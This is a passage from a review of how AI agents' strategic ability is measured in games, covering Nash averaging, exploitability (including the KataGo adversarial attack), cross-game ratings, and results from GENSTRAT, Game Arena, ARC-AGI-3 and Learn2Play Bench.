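Here *A* is the average result of agent *i* against agent *j*, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. In the pool with eight scissors players, the equilibrium gives a third of the probability each to rock, paper, and the scissors players as a group. Every agent gets a rating of 0, and adding a hundred more scissors players would not change the ratings or the three-way split.

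The same method can rate agents on tasks, with one person picking the agent and the other picking a task on which it does badly. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to agents for Atari video games, human players tied with the best agents. They concluded that, as of 2018, agents had not yet surpassed human performance on Atari.

Nash averaging can ignore most of the data. In Game Arena's poker tournament, GPT-5.2 won more than half of its matches against each of the other nine models, so the equilibrium of the picking game would be to always pick GPT-5.2. Every other model's rating would then depend only on its matches against GPT-5.2, and the results of 36 of the 45 pairings would not count. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 each won 42% of their matches against GPT-5.2, so they would tie, even though o3 did not lose to any of the other eight models. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) object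 in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* that the method may likewise judge agents on only a few tasks. They also consider it highly constraining to require that copies of a task never affect the result, and show that this requirement can have counter-intuitive effects.

Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed a less drastic change, multidimensional Elo, which adds more numbers to each player's rating so that the ratings can represent cycles. But according to Lanctot and colleagues, adding copies of agents can still distort the ratings.

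Nash averaging works for games between two sides with opposite interests. Some evaluations have a third element, such as the prompt that two chatbots answer or the role that two models play. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) explains that payoff ratings, an earlier attempt to cover games with more players, lost the guarantee that adding copies of a model leaves the ratings unchanged. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) restored that guarantee for a three-player game. A "king" and a "rebel" each pick a model, and a third player picks a prompt. The king gains when its model gives the better answer, and the rebel gains when the king loses. The rebel is also penalised for picking the same model as the king. The third player gains when the two answers differ in quality, so it favours prompts that separate strong models. A model's rating is what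 the king would gain or lose by switching to it in equilibrium.

Such games often have many equilibria, and the usual rule is to favor the one with the most evenly spread probabilities. Under that rule, if there were nine copies of one prompt and a single different prompt, the copies would together start with 90% of the weight. Liu and colleagues also measure evenness, but treat prompts as the same to the extent that they produce the same results, so the nine copies together start with half the weight.

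A test of the method used 17 models and 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Gemini dropped sharply under Elo once 250 copies had been added, but stayed first under the equilibrium ratings even with 500. Gemini also judged the answers, so its first place is weak evidence of its strength, but the test still shows that the copies did not move the equilibrium ratings.

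The method needs a result for every pair of models on every prompt, which Liu and colleagues expect to become difficult beyond tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts. A small set of prompts largely determines the ratings. The guarantee covers only exact copies, although Liu and colleagues found in their tests that near-copies worsened the results only gradually.

Game Arena uses a version of this method for Werewolf, with roles in place of prompts. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adjusted it to give less weight to roles with very noisy results. Elo and two methods borrowed from voting theory ranked the eight models in the same order as this method did. The adjusted method's main benefits were narrower confidence intervals and the breakdown by role.

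Whether copies should count depends on what the score is meant to measure. If eight out of ten opponents that a system will face throw scissors, a plain average, not an equilibrium rating, is the right estimate of its winnings. The equilibrium rating makes more sense when the pool only reflects which models were available to the tester.

### Exploitability

All these ratings describe results against opponents in the pool. Exploitability describes the worst case. For a strategy σ in a two-player zero-sum game, it is

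$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = v - \min_{\tau} u(\sigma, \tau)$$

where *u*(σ, τ) is the average payoff of σ against an opponent strategy τ, and *v* is the value of the game. The minimum is over every possible opponent, including ones that nobody has built.

A player who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each loses an average of 0.25 a round to the best response, which is always throwing paper. The value of the game is 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. But the same player breaks even against the equilibrium strategy.

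A strategy can break even against perfect play and still be easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock breaks even against an equilibrium opponent, but has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. In larger games, an equilibrium opponent profits from outright mistakes, such as folding an unbeatable hand, but not from reasonable moves used in the wrong proportions, such as bluffing too often. In GENSTRAT, Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 games exactly. The strongest models played these games at the value of the equilibrium, while weaker models lost to it. This suggests that the strong models made few outright mistakes, but an opponent who studied their habits might still beat them.

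To calculate exploitability exactly, a tester needs to know how likely the agent is to make each move in each situation. That is feasible for a small game and a program with a written-out strategy. With a language model, the tester would have to present every situation many times and count the answers. Alternatively, the tester can train an opponent against a fixed copy of the agent. This opponent's winnings are a lower limit on exploitability, because a better-trained opponent might win more.

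The best-known case comes from Go, where in 2022 and 2023 a team led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained programs solely to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program. These attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where it plays at a superhuman level. They won by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing good Go. They lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the threat until it could no longer save the stones. Human players later learned the trick and used it to beat strong Go programs. Ratings from matches among ordinary Go programs would not have revealed this weakness, since none of those programs played this way.

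KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. A 2024 follow-up study by several of the same researchers tested that defence and two others, a different type of neural network and repeated rounds of training against new attackers. Some of the defences worked against the old attackers, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick.

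*The Hawk Effect*, a 2026 paper about such collapses, concludes that one number is not enough to describe a deployed system's intelligence. It proposes measuring how much work an adaptive attacker must do to make the system fail, as well as how the system performs on standard tasks. This would distinguish a Go program that can be beaten with little work from an equally strong one that withstands an attack involving much more work. The measure has the same limitation as testing with any trained opponent, because the work one attacker needed is only an upper limit on what a cleverer attacker would need.

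Cost is a further obstacle for language models. Plomecka and colleagues paid about $35 for a 100-hand poker match between two models. Even if the attacker cost nothing to run, 100,000 practice matches against such a model would cost well over $1 million.

### Combining results from several games

A test of strategic generality also has to combine games whose scores can't be compared directly, such as poker chips and chess results. Plomecka and colleagues did this for 39 models and ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and two team games. They reduced every match to a win, draw or loss and fitted one Bradley–Terry model to all the results. They weighted each match by 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of matches in that game, so that each game has the same total weight however many matches it has.

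With 39 models there are 741 possible pairs in each game, and many of the matches would be a waste of money because the better model is obvious after a few. The testers' scheduler, which runs separately in each game, refits the ratings as results come in and calculates how sure it is about the order of each pair:

$$q_{ij} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\theta_i-\theta_j|}{\sqrt{V_{ij}}}\right)$$

The numerator is the estimated difference in strength, *V* is the variance of that estimate, and Φ converts the ratio into a probability under a normal distribution. If *q* is 0.95 or less, the pair keeps its full target of *T* matches in each seating order. Above 0.95, the target falls to

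$$T_{\text{eff}} = \left\lfloor (1-x^3)\,T \right\rfloor, \qquad x = 20\,(q-0.95)$$

For a poker pair with a target of 100 matches, a *q* of 0.98 gives an *x* of 0.6 and lowers the target to 78. A *q* of 0.99 lowers it to 48. Results against shared opponents also reduce *V*, so two models may need few direct matches if each has already played many others. If new results make the order less certain, the target rises again.

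The scheduler used 147,015 matches instead of the planned 384,200, a saving of 61.7%, and cut the bill from $3.8 million to $1.4 million. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other played nearly all their planned matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart played about 16% of theirs. The saving is measured against targets that the testers set without statistically calculating how many matches they needed. The scheduler also wrongly counted each match in the two team games as four results, so it stopped too early there. In the other eight games, the saving was 61.9%.

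To test whether the shorter schedule gives the same ranking, Plomecka and colleagues ran the scheduler on recorded results from an earlier chess tournament, in which 18 models had played all 6,120 planned games. They did this 200 times, with the games in a different order each time. The scheduler used 1,462 games on average. The table compares its ranking with one from the same number of games divided equally among the pairs of models.

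| Compared with the full tournament | Scheduler | Equal division |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Same five models at the top | 100% of runs | 54.5% of runs |
| Runner-up wrongly placed first | 77.5% of runs | 47.0% of runs |
| Typical error in a rating | 36 points | 34 points |

Dividing the smaller number of games equally already gets almost 98% of the pairs right, so most of the saving comes from the full tournament having been longer than necessary. The scheduler adds a sensible stopping point and gives more games to close pairs. Its poor record on first place is less serious because the full tournament separated the top two models by only 7 points, well within the margin of error. The testers could check the scheduler against a complete set of real results only in chess.

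Giving each game equal weight brings back the problem of copies. Five of the ten games are two-player board games with nothing hidden, so they make up half of the combined rating. When Plomecka and colleagues gave equal weight to each category of game instead, only 30 of the 741 pairs of models changed order, and no model moved more than four places. Leaving out any one game did not change which models were in the top four.

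No single strength rating fits a model's results in all ten games. Two models' ratings differ by 235 points on average within one game, but by only 92 on the combined scale, because leads in different games partly cancel. The combined rating therefore depends on which matches a model plays. In simulations, Plomecka and colleagues removed each model and let the scheduler add it back. The three strongest models ended up 61 to 71 points below their original ratings because the scheduler had given them fewer matches against weak opponents. Ratings can also shift when the pool changes. GPT-5.5's combined rating fell from 311 to 284 between two releases of the leaderboard, although neither the model nor its harness had changed.

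Two agents with nearly equal combined ratings can also perform very differently in individual games. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 247 and 243 points in the first release. In their direct matches, Claude Opus 5 won 54 of 68 games of checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, while GPT-5.6 Sol won all eight games of chess and 118 of 200 poker matches.

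## How well do current models play unfamiliar games, and is that one ability or several?

The strongest language models of 2026 make very few mistakes in small card games they have never seen. It is less clear whether the best models at those games would also be the best at a different kind of contest. The results of two large 2026 tournaments seem to support opposite conclusions.

Earlier results were much weaker. In 2025, Verma and colleagues tested seven models on gg-bench, their set of 126 games invented by o1. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two smaller models won 7% to 10% of their games. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, won 31% to 36%. The models' opponents were programs that a better program could beat about nine times out of ten, so even the reasoning models were far from playing well.

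### Fifty new card games

In April and May 2026, Shadarevian and colleagues had nine models play one another in the fifty card games of the GENSTRAT benchmark. They added three newer models in September, each against three to five opponents, which brought the total to 40,412 matches. Each match was a single deal.

The table gives each model's strength in chips, where 0 is the average of the twelve models. In a typical deal, the stronger of two models should win half the difference between their strengths from the weaker one.

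| Model | All 50 games (95% interval) | Easiest 16 games | Hardest 17 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 (0.52 to 0.94) | −0.03 | +1.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | +0.21 | +1.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 (0.42 to 0.84) | +0.25 | +1.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 (0.56 to 0.70) | +0.29 | +0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 (0.34 to 0.56) | +0.23 | +0.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 (0.24 to 0.64) | +0.28 | +0.86 |
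| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 (0.08 to 0.25) | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) | +0.16 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.06) | −0.06 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 (−0.56 to −0.39) | −0.08 | −0.90 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 (−0.64 to −0.47) | −0.15 | −1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 (−2.67 to −2.45) | −1.32 | −3.68 |

The order at the top is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 nearly tied in their direct matches, and the intervals of the top four models all overlap. The broad groups are more certain, because when the testers left out any one game, models changed places only within the top six, the middle three or the bottom three.

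On the easiest games, eleven of the twelve models are within half a chip of one another, and GPT-6 Astra is only average. On the hardest games, the same eleven are spread over 2.3 chips. Shadarevian and colleagues chose their measure of difficulty partly for how well it separates the models, so this comparison needs some care. But the same pattern appeared when they sorted the games by temporal contingency alone, which is how much the choice between moves depends on unseen cards and later play. They had calculated this without using any model's results, and the gap between the best and worst models still rose from 1.8 chips in the lowest third of games to 5.0 in the highest.

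Larger stakes explain part of this increase. The most cautious scale the researchers tried divides each game's margins by how much the models' own margins varied. On that scale, the gap on the eight hardest games was only 1.12 times the gap on all fifty.

Weaker models lose many of their chips through basic errors. More than half of what the bottom three models lose to the top six comes from deals where they hold weak hands, and the mistake that loses them the most chips is calling a bet with a weak hand. The top six rarely do this. They differ from one another mainly in hard games with high temporal contingency.

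### Play against an equilibrium

A tournament between models only measures how good they are relative to each other. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore calculated equilibrium strategies for 27 of the fifty games and had ten models play against them. Breaking even is the best result a player can expect against such an opponent. The five strongest models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips a deal (95% interval −0.24 to +0.28). The three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal.

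That interval is wide enough to include a loss of nearly a quarter of a chip, so scores for individual decisions are more informative. The researchers calculated the regret of 66,306 decisions from the tournament. Regret is how many chips a move gives up compared with the best available move, if both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions. The strongest models as a group had zero regret in 98% of decisions on the easiest third of the games and 93% on the hardest third. The weakest models had zero regret in 89% and 69%, respectively.

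However, the solved games are mostly easy ones, and the researchers could score only two games from the hardest third. Most of the unsolved games are too large to solve on one computer. Even a partial sample of one of the hardest games contained millions of distinct situations. Near-perfect play in the solved games is therefore weak evidence of how well the models play the games in which they differ most, where testers can only compare the models with one another.

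The models also do not randomise as an equilibrium requires. The researchers gave each model the same prompt ten times at points where the equilibrium strategy mixes several moves. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all ten times at 91% of these points, which in principle lets an opponent predict it. In these small games, an ideal opponent would gain only about 0.02 chips a deal from how GPT-6 Astra plays at these points, compared with 0.06 for the top group on average and 0.13 for the weakest models. These figures assume that each model plays perfectly everywhere else, so its full exploitability could be higher.

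Near-perfect play does not always win the most chips. One game uses only a jack, a queen and a king, and its rules reveal who holds the queen. Anyone who bets against that player therefore has the king or is bluffing with the jack. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 both worked out the equilibrium, in which a player with the jack bluffs nine times out of thirteen and the player with the queen does equally well by calling or folding. But Llama always called with the queen, so each of GPT-6 Astra's bluffs against it lost six chips. GPT-5.4 folded the queen, which worked well because hardly anyone in the tournament bluffed. GPT-6 Astra's strength in this game was −0.95, although it played too few matches for this number to be reliable.

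### Chess, poker and Werewolf

Game Arena uses three famous games, so it tests much less directly how models play unfamiliar ones. It is useful here because it compares the same models across very different games. In February 2026, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose leading models from five companies. Eleven of these models played chess, ten played poker and eight played Werewolf.

In chess, each model received the position and the moves so far as text, but no list of legal moves. A model that proposed four unacceptable moves in a row lost the game. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 often needed more than ten corrections in a game, so a low chess score partly reflects trouble keeping track of the board. The models played about equally well in the opening, perhaps because they had memorised standard moves, and the stronger ones pulled ahead in the middle of the game. Starting the games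 from twenty popular openings hardly changed the ranking.

The poker test was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in sessions of 100 hands. The models could read the record of every earlier hand in the session, including their opponent's cards. Their instructions were to play close to an equilibrium strategy and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. Werewolf added open discussion, so a model also had to persuade others and judge what they said.

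| Model | Chess (Elo) | Poker (big blinds won per 100 hands) | Werewolf (equilibrium rating, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +6 | −0.36 |
| o3 | 1009 | +30 | did not play |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +47 | −1.12 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27 | −5.28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19 | −5.23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −95 | −6.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +18 | −1.31 |
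| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +13 | −3.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | did not play | did not play |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10 | did not play |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview led in chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker (95% interval: −19 to −11). It played too cautiously. When it acted first, it raised with only 53% of its hands, while six of the ten models raised with more than 85%. When opponents raised, it folded 44% of the time and re-raised only 6% of the time, while GPT-5.2, the winner, folded 8% of the time. Both players usually hold weak hands in two-player poker, so a player who folds this often gives away many small pots. Raising often isn't enough to win, though, since GPT-5 mini did so and finished last.

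Gemini's losses look more like the result of a bad habit than a general weakness at betting games. A later version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was among the top four in the GENSTRAT tournament, which consists entirely of betting games. Google may have corrected the habit, or the habit may do less harm in the GENSTRAT games.

Claude Opus 4.5 shows the reverse pattern, finishing eighth in chess but fourth in both poker and Werewolf. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that strength is "not consistent across games".

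### Why the two tournaments seem to disagree

Shadarevian and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion after testing ten models on six more games. Three were card games involving secret objectives, card drafting and bluffing about when to end the game. The others were a board game with hidden areas, a repeated market competition between two firms, and a contract negotiation. The models' results on single games correlated with the original ranking at between 0.66 and 0.88, while their average results over all six correlated at 0.95.

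Averaging explains much of the disagreement. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compare one game with another, while the figure of 0.95 compares an average over fifty games with an average over six. Suppose that the strength of model *m* in game *g* is

$$\alpha_{m,g} = \mu_m + \delta_{m,g}$$

where μ is the model's overall strength and δ is how much better or worse it does in that particular game. Let *q* be the variance of δ divided by the variance of μ. If the δ values in different games are unrelated, the expected correlation between the models' averages over *k* games and over *k* other games is

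$$r_k = \frac{1}{1+q/k}$$

Shadarevian and colleagues estimate *q* at 0.34 after removing sampling noise. Without Llama, whose very poor results inflate the variance of μ, *q* rises to 0.65 (95% interval 0.14 to 1.31). A *q* of 0.65 implies that results correlate at about 0.61 between two single games, 0.90 between two sets of six games and 0.99 between two sets of fifty. A ranking from one game can therefore predict the ranking in the next game poorly, even if a ranking from many games predicts the average ranking across many others well.

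The results for the six new games are consistent with this. Correlations between pairs of these games, calculated from the published strengths, range from 0.47 to 0.85 and average about 0.68. In Game Arena, the correlation between chess and Werewolf is 0.62, which is within that range. Poker's correlations are much lower, at 0.16 with chess and 0.21 with Werewolf. But these estimates are imprecise because they come from only ten models, and a rough 95% interval for the 0.16 runs from −0.5 to 0.7. The results of both tournaments are consistent with individual games sharing a moderate amount of skill, with poker possibly sharing less.

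A wide range of models also makes a ranking look more stable, because almost any game will place GPT-6 Astra above Llama 3.3 70B. The correlation between the original ranking and the average over the six new games is 0.95 for all ten models but 0.7 for the five strongest. For those five, the correlation in individual games ranges from −0.4 in the board game to 0.7 in the game of secret objectives. Five models are too few to be conclusive, but the 0.95 correlation clearly reflects the gap between strong and weak models more than the order of the best ones.

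The shared format may raise the GENSTRAT correlations too. All its games, including the six new ones, run on the same engine and come with a written rulebook, so a model that reads long rules well has an advantage in every game. The fifty original rulebooks run from about 8,600 to nearly 39,000 characters. Llama does worse in games with many possible situations, but more than half of this effect disappeared after controlling for rulebook length. Length mattered much less for most other models. Formatting errors cannot explain the ranking, since even the worst model needed a random replacement move only 0.33% of the time.

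Game Arena's correlations between games may be lower because its games are famous. If one company trains its models on more chess and another on more poker, each model gains strengths that do not carry over to other games. Neither tournament can test this explanation, because no model took part in both. A direct test would have the same models play chess, poker and a large set of generated games.

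### Strategic skill or general capability

A ranking that carries over to many games might simply reflect how capable each model is at everything. Shadarevian and colleagues checked this against LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. For the ten models, the GENSTRAT ranking and the six-game average both correlate with LMArena at 0.72. The correlation that remains between *x* and *y* when *z* is held fixed is

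$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}} = \frac{0.95-0.72^2}{1-0.72^2} \approx 0.90$$

The 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. The researchers added this six-game check afterwards. Their planned version used the three games that all ten models had completed by then, and gave 0.98.

GENSTRAT therefore measures something that LMArena does not. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest LMArena score of the ten models but ranks only fifth among them on the original fifty games, while GPT-6 Astra ranks first on those games and fifth on LMArena. However, LMArena scores come from people voting on chatbot answers, who reward style and helpfulness as well as reasoning. The ability common to the GENSTRAT games could still be a general ability to reason through difficult problems, which a mathematics or programming test might measure equally well. Controlling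 for scores on such tests would be a stronger check.

After subtracting each model's average, Shadarevian and colleagues found that one factor accounts for 38% of the remaining variation in where each model does well. Because the averages were removed, this factor leaves out overall strength. It mostly describes which games spread the models further apart, and games with high temporal contingency score highest on it. The 38% is only slightly above 33%, the level that noise alone would stay below in 95% of cases. The estimates of *q* are a better guide to how general the skill is. They imply that overall strength accounts for about 75% of the differences between models within a typical game, or about 61% when Llama is excluded.

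Even a large general component is not necessarily a single ability. Training a larger model for longer may improve its arithmetic, planning and reading all at once, so these separate skills would rise and fall together across models. Rankings alone cannot distinguish several skills that improve together from a single strategic skill.

Some results suggest that playing unfamiliar games takes several skills. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the new board game and third in the market, but sixth to eighth in the three card games. In the negotiation, stronger models reliably claimed more of each deal, and their earnings had a correlation of 0.82 with the original ranking. The value the two sides created together had a correlation of only 0.54 with that ranking.

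### Predicting one new game

A model's average score is not enough to predict how it will do in one particular game. With Llama excluded, a model's strength in a single game typically differs from its overall strength by about 0.36 chips. That is more than the 0.27 chips between first and sixth place in the tournament, so one new game can easily reorder the top six.

A game's properties help only partly with the prediction. Shadarevian and colleagues fitted a smooth function to each model's strength across the five axes that describe the games, and predicted each game from the other 49. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4, the function explained about a third of the variation between games. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it explained 14%. The researchers call what remains "local jaggedness" and calculate it as

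$$J_m = \sqrt{\max\!\big(0,\ \operatorname{Var}_g(r_{m,g}) - \overline{\mathrm{se}_{m,g}^2}\big)}$$

Here *r* is the prediction error for one game, and se is the statistical error in the model's measured strength in that game. Subtracting the second term removes the variation that luck would produce. The result is measured in units of the spread of a game's payoffs under random play. A high value means that a model's strength varies widely between games that look alike on the five axes, so doing well in one is weak evidence that it will do well in a similar one.

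Llama was the most jagged model at 0.35, followed by Qwen at 0.17, and every other model scored 0.12 or less. A low score does not guarantee that a model is predictable, because two games can match on all five axes and still differ in a way that affects the model's play. Scores near 0.1 are also hard to interpret, because a smooth but curved relationship with no jumps scored 0.11 in a check with artificial data.

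In an earlier version of the study with nine models, Shadarevian and colleagues described the GPT and Claude models they tested as noticeably more volatile than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The later scores of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08 do not support that difference because their intervals overlap heavily.

### Comparisons with people

No people played in either tournament, although Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues consulted professional poker players about the instructions and matched the chess models against a chess engine at several levels. In the solved GENSTRAT games, the equilibrium strategy partly substitutes for a human comparison. No person could expect to do better than break even against it, so the strongest models do at least as well against it as an expert would. An expert might still win more than the models from weak players, or handle the larger games better.

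Some studies do include people, but they test judgements about games, which is a different task from finding winning moves. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), people and models judged 121 two-player board games, mostly new variants of tic-tac-toe, before playing any of them. About twenty people answered each question about a game's likely result or how much fun it would be. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), o1 predicted results for the same games. Its predictions were closer to both human judgements and the mathematically correct values than those of other language models, but still well short of perfect.

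*Game2Player* (2026) includes PlayerBench, a test of actual play that compares models with 15 first-time human players. The strongest commercial models score about 60% on it. But the score measures progress through video games, so it does not show how models compare with people when playing against opponents who adapt.

Researchers could compare people with the models directly by having people read the GENSTRAT rulebooks and play against the models. This would be slow, because most people would need about half an hour to read the longest rulebook before their first deal.

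## Do agents learn the rules and the opponent while they play?

The strongest models of 2026 can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, sometimes in fewer moves than people need. There is much less evidence that they can learn how an opponent plays, because few tests have a model face the same opponent often enough to measure this.

Strategic generality requires adapting both to new rules and to opponents who adapt in return. Rules stay the same after a player learns them, but an opponent's behavior can change. For example, a poker player who discovers that an opponent folds too often can profit by bluffing more, but the opponent may notice and fold less. A test with new rules and no opponent therefore measures only adaptation to novelty.

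### Learning curves, action counts and regret

The most direct way to measure learning is to plot an agent's score on each successive attempt. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, reduce this learning curve to two numbers. If *y* is the score on attempt *t* out of *T*, the learning gain is

$$LG = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T} y_t-\sum_{t=1}^{k} y_t\right), \qquad k=\min\!\big(3,\lfloor T/2\rfloor\big)$$

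One measure of learning is the average score on the last few attempts minus the average score on the first few. Another is the learning slope, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores on all the attempts.

In one run, an agent built on Claude Opus 5 scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 in a game about combining ingredients into gems. For these scores, the formula gives a gain of 83 − 63.5 = 19.5, and the slope is 7.6 points per attempt. Both numbers are high even though the agent barely improved after its second attempt. A low gain can also be misleading, because an agent that plays well from the start has little room to improve.

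When an agent plays each game only once, testers can count the actions it needs to solve the game and compare that with the number people need. An agent that quickly understands the game uses fewer actions than one that has to try everything.

In repeated contests, researchers often use regret, which compares the agent's winnings with those of the best single move in hindsight:

$$R_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a,b_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t)$$

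Here *a*ₜ is the agent's move in round *t*, *b* is the opponent's move, and *u* is the agent's payoff. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors throws rock six times, paper twice and scissors twice. Always throwing paper would have won six rounds and lost two, for a total payoff of 4. An agent that scored 1 has a regret of 3, or 0.3 per round. If the opponent keeps favoring rock and the agent learns this, the regret per round should shrink as the match goes on.

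The regret formula treats the opponent's moves as fixed, so it can give absurd results when the opponent responds to what the agent does. In 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, with the payoffs that Kejriwal and colleagues used, an agent that always cooperates earns 600. Its regret is 400, because tit-for-tat also cooperates in every round and defecting against those moves would have earned 1,000. An agent that always defects earns only 109 (10 in the first round and 1 in each of the others), but its regret is zero.

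Policy regret corrects this by comparing what the agent earned with what another strategy would have earned if the opponent had reacted to it. With only these two strategies in the comparison, the cooperator's policy regret is 0 and the defector's is 491. To calculate it, a tester must be able to rerun the opponent against other strategies, which is easy if the opponent is a short program but expensive if it is a language model.

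Shadarevian and colleagues calculated regret in the GENSTRAT games by comparing individual moves with equilibrium play, so a model can have zero regret without learning anything about its opponent.

### ARC-AGI-3: unknown rules, no opponent

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a set of turn-based games as a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It isn't told what the controls do or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

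The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players could rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They also ran random play for up to a million steps to check that luck alone would not finish any level after the tutorial. To test whether two games were too alike, they looked for one program that could solve both. If that program was no more than half as long as separate solutions to the two games combined, the games were probably too alike.

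Scoring depends on action efficiency, which compares how many actions the agent and people need on each level. An action is a move that affects the game, so reasoning and tool calls inside the model do not count. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among only the people who completed it. The designers had tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for puzzle-solving ability.

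Scores rose quickly in 2026. In March, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries only its own notes from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens long conversations to fit the context window. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores at different reasoning settings.

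| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at full effort. Much of the shortfall in the Standard harness therefore seems to come from Astra losing track of earlier work, and less of it from failing to infer the rules. ARC Prize does not explain why Astra's Standard score is lower at low effort than at none.

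Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. This describes the harness poorly, because keeping earlier reasoning gives the model no hints about a game. But the harness makes some comparisons unfair. Astra's 99.9% was widely compared with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW notes that the lower figure came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retained reasoning and compaction tripled Sol's score. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

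At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out the mechanics, it usually needs about as many actions as a person. It had expected people to keep an advantage even after models could finish the games. In its notes, Astra recorded positions, rules and planned moves in a compact shorthand that it made up for each game.

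These counts show that Astra needed little experience of each game, but they don't measure how much reasoning it needed. It could reason before each move for as long as its settings allowed, with no score penalty. People tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, so they averaged roughly ten minutes per game.

ARC-AGI-3 lacks the kind of opponent needed to test strategic generality, one that adapts to the player. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra, in a separate setup that allowed it to run code, wrote one program to handle combat and another to predict the patrols. But the games' mechanics are deterministic, so a player who has worked out a patrol's rule can rely on it, whereas a human guard might change the route after being evaded twice. Even a perfect score is therefore evidence only about how well an agent adapts to novelty.

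### Learn2Play Bench: strange rules and repeated attempts

Li and colleagues tested whether agents improve when they play the same game several times. They designed 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game about office life, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work doesn't. Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, the agent knows its goal and sees a list of available actions, but it must discover what the actions do.

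Agents made ten attempts at each of the five hardest games and five at each of the others, and repeated the whole sequence three times from scratch. The models' weights did not change, so any learning had to come from what the harness retained. Li and colleagues expressed each result as a percentage of a reference score, which is the proven maximum for 14 of the games. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game for comparison. Claude Code and OpenCode, which appear in the table, are harnesses built for programming.

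| Player | Average attempt | Best attempt | Learning slope | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 53.5 | 84.3 | 7.33 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 62.3 | 81.8 | 6.59 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (OpenCode) | 61.0 | 80.1 | 5.22 | 23.0 |
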